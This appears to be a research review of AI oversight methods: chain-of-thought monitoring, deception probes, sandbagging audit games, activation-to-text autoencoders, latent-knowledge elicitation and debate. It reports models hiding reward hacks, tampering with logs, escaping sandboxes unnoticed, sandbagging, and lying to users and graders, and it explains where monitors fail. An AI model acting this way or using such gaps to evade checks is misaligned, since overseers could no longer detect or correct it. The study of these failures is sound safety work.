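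By the autumn, developers were reporting that their new models were harder to monitor. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI found that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had fallen significantly, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. The two trends are difficult to separate. A monitor raised fewer serious flags for Astra, but it relied partly on Astra's reasoning text, so the drop could reflect safer behaviour or reasoning that was harder to monitor.

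UK AISI has made the most useful independent measurements, tracking the properties that monitorability depends on in tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, based on how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, earlier models the institute had tested could solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes, and Astra solved problems that would take about 40. Both times are estimates, and nobody knows how skill at competition problems translates into, say, planning a sabotage. Still, a single new model made this jump, so a developer that hopes to see the limit approaching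 gradually may get very little warning.

UK AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models can do this when told to, and the institute has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

Models seem to respond to being watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. But when some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning about this stayed transparent. METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully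 tampered with the reasoning itself.

### Why better models write less of what matters

In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The proxies were controllability and how much a model can do without a chain of thought. They examined how each responds to pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models.

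Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next tokens. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity or certain changes in architecture reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can instead increase controllability.

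The last of these findings seems to conflict with the March finding that more post-training was associated with less controllability. Post-training covers many procedures, so its effect may depend on which ones a developer uses. If so, a reassuring score for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, even at the same company.

The pretraining result is the most troubling because developers can hardly avoid it. They can stop rewarding tidy reasoning text, but the purpose of pretraining is to improve prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the relationship holds strongly across models, and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures as OpenAI has done. Models also differ in other ways, so a correlation can't show that perplexity is the only cause. draganover also points to reports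 that Astra is a looped transformer. If so, much of Astra's jump on the maths problems may come from its architecture, which OpenAI chose.

Pachocki and colleagues rightly call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can follow instructions about what it writes may never shape its text unprompted. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale towards more intelligent systems. Constantin reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also warned against a race into unmonitorability.

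### Can training keep the text informative?

If each better model can do more without writing out its reasoning, then for each harmful act there should be a level of capability beyond which a model no longer needs to write anything down to carry it out. On this view, developers can delay the point at which overseers can no longer monitor models by reading their reasoning, but can't prevent it. Others emphasise that models reason as they do because of how people trained them, and that people could train them differently.

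Google has some of the clearest evidence that training affects how far overseers can rely on written reasoning. Its safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure directly on the reasoning text. During the run, the share of reward hacks, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% rarer in the reasoning.

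Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model mentioned would then have fallen from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only those would have concluded that training was reducing reward hacking by a tenth, when it was actually increasing it by a quarter. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the pressure on the text, which a developer can choose not to apply, caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

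Capability alone doesn't seem to determine how well a model can control its reasoning text. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, does this better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, score higher than OpenAI's.

Training might also restore monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought has high mutual information with its output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a model that answers yes and no equally often, the chain of thought and the answer share one bit of information if the chain of thought always shows which answer is coming, and none if it is the same either way. This reward needs no monitor and no examples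 of misbehaviour, so the model isn't learning to satisfy the system that will later check it.

The extra stage improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. These models had been trained to write less, trained against a monitor, or trained on artificial documents. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra stage also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe answers.

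These results are promising, but all three models needed the text, and draganover worries about a model that doesn't. Such a model might learn to write text that predicts its output well. If the output is a program with a deliberate flaw, the text could describe the program accurately without revealing that the flaw was deliberate.

Preserving the text may also have drawbacks. The position paper and the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, both discuss process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This might make models safer but their text less revealing, and neither document says developers must always protect the text. The position paper suggests that a developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training could go back to an earlier version. That version would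 probably also be less capable, and the Forum warns that commercial pressure could lead developers to lose this view of a model's reasoning.

The evidence favours the threshold view for text that models need, and the training view for text that they tend to write. Bakker and Anwar's method does not make a capable model need its chain of thought again. Only a different architecture or a weaker model would do that. But training choices can evidently determine whether a model mentions nine hacks in ten or only six, so careless training could leave many more hacks unmentioned.

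### When to stop counting on it

Once a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, incriminating text is still good evidence of a problem, but harmless text is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Passing a test is similarly weak evidence if an ill-intentioned model would usually pass it too.

A developer can therefore keep using the monitor long after a lack of warnings has stopped being good evidence of safety. To tell when this has happened, the developer needs to know what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this a condition for any safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe using only unwritten reasoning, and that its written reasoning can be monitored. Tests like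 UK AISI's maths problems begin to address the first requirement, but they would have to cover dangerous tasks, and a model might fail those on purpose.

Overseers can monitor an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. If the action monitor misses 50% of misbehaviour, the reasoning monitor misses 10%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 5%. If the reasoning monitor starts to miss 60%, together they miss 30%.

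Monitoring actions seems to be getting harder too. UK AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped that sandbox unnoticed in 32% of its attempts.

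The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. UK AISI likewise thinks monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

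## Can deception be read from a model's internals?

A model that no longer writes down its plans still has to compute them, which leaves traces in its activations. An overseer who can't learn enough from the model's behaviour or written reasoning might look there instead. But it is much easier to find a sign of deception inside a model than to rule deception out, which is what a developer deciding whether to release the model would like to do.

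### Why ruling deception out is so hard

In 2022, Evan Hubinger arranged eight problems that interpretability would have to solve into a "tech tree", in which the harder problems depend on the easier ones. The easiest is to explain one chosen part of a model, for example by showing that a certain neuron detects cats. Showing that nothing in the model detects cats is much harder, because the researcher has to account for the whole model. Hubinger calls these best-case and worst-case transparency. Ruling out deception is a worst-case problem, since a model might misbehave only in a situation that testers can't reproduce.

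Reading a model's internals is harder if the model is deceptive, which for Hubinger means it understands its training well enough to play along with it. Such a model could evade the researchers' tools without knowing how they work, by behaving well and rarely thinking about doing anything else until something very unusual happened. Hubinger compares this to people learning to beat a lie detector by changing how they think.

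A tool that works only on models that aren't trying to evade it can't establish that a model is honest. Hubinger proposes acting before deception starts. Developers could stop some precondition for deception from developing while the model is still honest, but they would need tools that stay accurate even when a model is trained against them. In 2022, he saw essentially no progress on such tools.

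### How a probe turns activations into an alarm

The simplest detector is a linear probe. Researchers collect transcripts labelled honest or deceptive, run the model on them and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ that best separate the two groups. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a 2026 comparison of such detectors, uses this standard formula as its baseline:

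$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose a layer has three activations, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.8, and $b$ is −1. For a transcript with activations 2, 1 and 3, the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 2.4 = 2.4. Adding $b$ gives 1.4, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of about 0.80. The probe raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.75 but not if it is 0.9.

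Researchers usually get examples of deception by telling a model to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and others trained an influential probe this way in 2025 and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

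*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many deception probes learn from true and false statements, so they detect lies rather than deception in general. They might miss a model that misleads someone with carefully chosen true statements.

Lying on instruction may also look different inside a model from lying to protect an aim. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something. One believed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models lying on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on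 the models trained to hide something. A judge that read the trained models' chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had also used the chain of thought to verify the hidden beliefs.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more elaborate probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. They tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a secret side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe scored a random step taken after the side task began higher than a random innocent step 98.7% of the time (its AUROC). The strongest language model that monitored only the agents' actions got 97.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points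 more of the largest Qwen model's bad steps than a leading open-weight monitor did.

The probes also did well on seven of Cooney and colleagues' trained liars and one new one, with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. A much simpler method did just as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method's median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, so looking at the activations added little on this test.

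The new model is the most worrying case. Its makers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When it described a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught 2% of its denials that it had this aim. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may, in a sense, believe what it says. An auditor who questioned it only as a free customer would probably have found nothing.

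### A hundred deceptive transcripts in a million

Even an excellent probe is hard to use on ordinary traffic if deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts are deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 transcripts and wrongly flag about 10,000. Investigators would have to read about 106 flagged transcripts for each real case. For half the flags to be correct, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about 0.01% of the honest transcripts.

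*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, shows that a probe with a high AUROC can fall far short of that standard. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. At the 1% rate, the million transcripts would produce about 19 true alarms and at least 10,000 false ones. The number of false alarms could be higher because the test measured the rate per turn, and a long transcript has many turns. The probe read the activations of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from Google's Gemini, so it could detect only what GLM picked up from Gemini's text and not anything missing from that text.

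False alarms are less of a problem if a probe only decides what to examine more closely. Google uses probes on Gemini to catch users who want help with cyberattacks. This is a different task from catching a deceptive model, but it has the same problem with false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears inputs below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. The language model examined fewer than 10% of inputs, yet the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. A probe needs very little extra compute because the monitored model computes the activations anyway.

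If a developer passed every alarm in the example to a second check that confirmed 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read them all. But this estimate holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check relies on a transcript in which the model gives an innocent explanation of what it did, it may dismiss real cases of deception.

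Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One reason is that when scores are averaged over a long text, thousands of harmless words outweigh a few suspicious ones. Probes that used the highest scores instead of the average did better. But the team's techniques did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted to evade them.

### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

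An audit has to judge a whole model. Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one team plants a hidden aim or behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an early version. One researcher might alter an image network so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing the network's mistakes.

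In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game for UK AISI. The auditors received five models and had to say which were deliberately doing badly on tests. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were doing so. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. Of the other three, one used too many double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was a copy of a weak model that the auditors already had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

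The auditors spent 160 hours on the five models without being allowed to train them. They were right about one and recommended deploying only Cedar. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and were right about two. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

During and after the game, Taylor and colleagues tried ten methods:

| Method | Type | Result |
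|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Missed Cedar and made innocent quirks look suspicious |
| Varying the prompt | Black-box | Often improved innocent models as much as sandbagging ones |
| Having the model write the user's side | Black-box | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | White-box | Right about Cedar, but quirks caused false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes | White-box | About as useful as deception probes |
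| Adding noise to activations | White-box | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders | White-box | Found some suspicious features, but perhaps not enough to win |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Training | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but improved some innocent models too |
| Training on a different test | Training | Worked on Cedar but not on narrow sandbagging |
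| Training the model not to refuse | Training | No effect on the sandbaggers |

The deception probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests, although transcripts and prompts had revealed nothing. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Their distrust was partly justified, because the double negatives also set off the probes in an innocent model, as the planting team had hoped. The auditors couldn't tell the correct result on Cedar from the false positives without an independent way to check the probes. On Oak, the probes gave no useful signal.

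The training result suggests that a developer who only wants to measure a model's abilities accurately can train every model on a correct answer. This removes any sandbagging but doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging.

### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that researchers have thought to ask. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in words without being told what to look for. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, the method works as follows:

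1. Record an activation from one layer of the model under study, at one token.
2. Give it to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only that text to another copy, the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. Compare the two lists. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a closer match and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of the text.

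The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

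This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, because some early runs without this step had produced garbled text even as the score rose. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

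Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The explanations kept describing the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

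In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on its own answer. A probe that only flagged deception would have made the model look more deceptive than it probably was.

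The closest case to natural deception came from Claude Mythos Preview. A training task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model had written nothing about misleading anyone in its reasoning.

The researchers conducting the audit also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the explanation for any token mentioned an evaluation. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions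 while coding and 26% for a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations. These figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude was aware of being tested. On a test about blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the passages where the model expressed it.

The explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, for example, one explanation named a source that wasn't in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, especially when they recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't do this for claims about what the model was thinking. Each explanation also takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token of a transcript becomes impractical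 beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### A hidden aim behind 47 habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method in an audit game that Marks and others created in 2025. The target was a small Claude model. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the systems that score models' answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the fictional study, the scoring systems gave those recipes higher scores. Auditors win if they discover the aim behind the odd habits. In earlier rounds, auditors needed access to the training data, which included the invented documents, to succeed.

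This time, the auditors were AI agents. With an autoencoder but no access to the training data, they won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Although the agents usually failed, reading the aim out of the model is an advance, because an aim that arises naturally may not come from any particular document.

It also helped that the researchers applied the autoencoder just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature connected with the hidden aim. The output of autoencoders at a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not the aim behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

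### How much would a clean result prove?

All these tests need models that researchers know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex, and it wouldn't be lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because establishing that a model secretly believes something else is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases whose lies they can detect by some other means.

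When a probe fails to detect deception, it is often unclear whether the probe or the label is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did worst, with an AUROC of 63%, on a model trained to underperform secretly at mathematics. The score rose to 93% once the transcript included an example of the model doing this. They argue, perhaps rightly, that without the example the model may not have believed that it had the hidden aim, in which case the label "deceptive" would be wrong.

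Planted aims may also be easier to find than natural ones, because someone chose them, training instilled them directly, and the researchers know roughly what success looks like. But they could instead be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag without reasoning about it, whereas a model that learned to sandbag by itself might reveal its strategy in its chain of thought. Researchers can't settle this without a natural example to compare.

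Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that these problems are unlikely to go away. He once thought interpretability was a realistic path, and perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards for very powerful systems. The usual argument for this view is that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour much more easily than its thoughts. Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks interpretability has equally basic ones. Its tools miss things, and nobody has a ground truth for measuring how much. Models also contain many half-learned rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Above all, finding no sign of deception can't establish that there is none, because even an auditor who understood 99% of a model couldn't rule out deception in the rest.

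Nanda thinks interpretability can add evidence to other methods, and that it is better at demonstrating misalignment than at ruling it out. He didn't conclude that researchers should stop working on it, and he was less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research.

An imperfect signal can still be useful. When a model passed a behavioural test, the auditor's estimate of the probability that it was ill-intentioned fell only from 10% to 8.2%. If the auditor then uses a probe that flags 60% of ill-intentioned models and 10% of well-intentioned ones, a flag raises that probability to about 35%, and the absence of one lowers it to 3.8%. Neither result is conclusive, but a flag would justify a much longer investigation.

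This depends on the probe making different mistakes from the behavioural test. If the ill-intentioned models that pass the test also avoid triggering the probe 85% of the time, a negative probe result lowers the probability that a model is ill-intentioned only from 8.2% to 7.7%. The Cedar result is encouraging because the probe responded to a model that had fooled every black-box method. However, the planting team wasn't allowed to train its models against probes, and Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training did defeat white-box detectors. Developers who want an independent signal therefore have to keep their probes out of training.

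Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs. An example of such a claim is that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain aim. Their evidence left the weak hope plausible but the strong one far from realistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues' better probes strengthen the weak hope considerably. The Bird Labs model is a good reason to doubt that these probes make the strong one realistic, since what a model believes about its aims may depend on the role it is playing.

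### When the model is better than its auditors

Probes have so far worked better on more capable models, which is a clear advantage as models improve. But people can label only the lies they recognise, so if a model knows more than they do, a probe trained on lies they can check must also detect lies they can't. There is some evidence that it can. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on statements that contradicted something in the transcript, yet the probes also detected false answers to politically sensitive questions by models from China. Researchers knew the right answers to those questions, however, so this doesn't directly test lies that people can't check. A probe for lying also wouldn't protect against honest mistakes, such as bad economic advice that the model believes is good.

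False alarms also do more harm as models get stronger. An investigator can read a flagged email and see whether the model lied. If the alarm concerns a proof or a power grid plan that nobody on the team can follow, reading it won't show whether the model lied, and the team may have to reject good work or ignore the alarm.

Audit games, like planted faults in debugging, still have a known answer when the model is better than people. But researchers can't easily reproduce a model that hides its aims more cleverly than the people who design the game. In the sandbagging game, the auditors lost even though the models were far weaker than today's best.

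Natural language autoencoders could improve along with the models, since copies of the model do the translating. But they translate into human words, which may fit badly if the model uses concepts that people don't have. The verbalizer also starts out as a copy of the model being checked for deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even when the original model wouldn't, because training rewards it for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation. That is a reasonable hope, but the model in their audit game had learned to conceal its aim from users and hadn't been trained to hide it from a verbalizer.

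Findings that people can confirm in some other way are the most likely to remain useful. For example, the explanations of the Russian replies could have been wrong, but the researchers learned from them what kind of training data to look for. Anyone who can read Russian and English can see that a prompt and its reply are in different languages.

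## What can overseers do when no person can check the answer?

A model that is better than all its overseers will give some answers that none of them can check, even if they can still confirm simple things, such as whether it replied in Russian. This makes many methods for training and supervising models unreliable, because they need somebody who can tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, developers reward answers that people rate highly, so if people highly rate an answer with a subtle mistake, training will encourage that mistake. Probes have the same weakness, because they learn from people's labels.

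*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that writes a million lines of very complex code. Its users couldn't reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, or whether the model's answers about it were honest. The model may well contain this information, so the problem is how to extract it.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. One sequence might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the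 camera so that the video still shows the diamond and looks the same as the first.

To predict the second video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Its developers could therefore train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train it only on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, so they have to hope its answers stay truthful on hard ones.

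Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the model's conclusions about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on every easy case, but when the thief has tampered with the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

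Suppose people label 1,000 training videos and get them all right. The direct translator and the human simulator both score 1,000, so training does not favour the honest one, the direct translator. If people mislabel 20 of the videos, the human simulator still scores 1,000 because it reproduces their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 980. Training then favours the human simulator, which tells people what they already believe.

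The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to compare two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it isn't, and reward reporters whose answers differ. A human simulator would give the same answer in both. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers in a way unrelated to the diamond.

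*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about this worry. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that does as well as possible on the training objective in all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, an honest model is possible, but no method that depends only on the model's behaviour can guarantee one.

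The title somewhat overstates the result. The second theorem doesn't show how likely a dishonest reporter is, and it doesn't rule out methods that choose between models by looking inside them. But it applies to many more sophisticated kinds of feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Developers have no ideal evaluator for the hard questions, so the model must extrapolate from good evaluators to a perfect one, and nothing guarantees it will do so honestly.

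### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, tested a more hopeful possibility. If a strong model already knows how to do a task, a weak teacher may only need to show it which task to do. The researchers used a weak model in place of a human teacher, so that they would still have ground truth for measuring the result. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the strong model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

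$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the weak teacher gets 60% right, the strong model gets 75% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A strong model that copied all its teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

When researchers trained GPT-4 to do language tasks using answers from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. This rose to nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, which made it less likely to copy the weaker model's errors. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers train models.

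Burns and colleagues point out two reasons why teaching a superhuman model would be harder for people than teaching GPT-4 was for GPT-2. Such a model would probably know a great deal about human errors, so it could imitate them, as the human simulator does, more easily than GPT-4 could imitate GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also read plenty of text by people who were good at these tasks, whereas no text shows superhuman performance. A wider gap between teacher and student may also be a problem in itself. With image networks, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered a steadily smaller share of the performance gap as the teacher got weaker.

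In 2026, the best result came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion weights to teach one with four billion which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, searched the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a sign of which reply was better. It then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with that sign.

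Not all of these methods worked in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a percentage point, which could have been noise. The agents also found ways to avoid solving the intended problem. On the mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right, so they didn't need the teacher.

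The bigger limitation is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their PGR each time. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, so those labels guided the search even though the agents never saw them. If the strong model were better than every person at a task, nobody could give the agents this score, because nobody could work out the ceiling.

### Letting two models argue

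Debate is meant to improve the judge instead. In the version that Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Developers then train the models on the verdicts. Proponents hope that a judge who could never have found the answer can still recognise a flaw once the other side points it out. This works only if false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

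Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Several early experiments had people or models answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate beat consultancy in some of these, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that part of the gain came from debaters quoting the story to the judge. Quoting may not help the overseer of a superhuman model, who could have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it. Many experiments also made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a model that chose its own answer.

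*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. Across its experiments, 507 people judged questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

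The result is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The debate group started lower, so the groups differed afterwards by about 9 points, not 16. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often, so an overseer could act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest.

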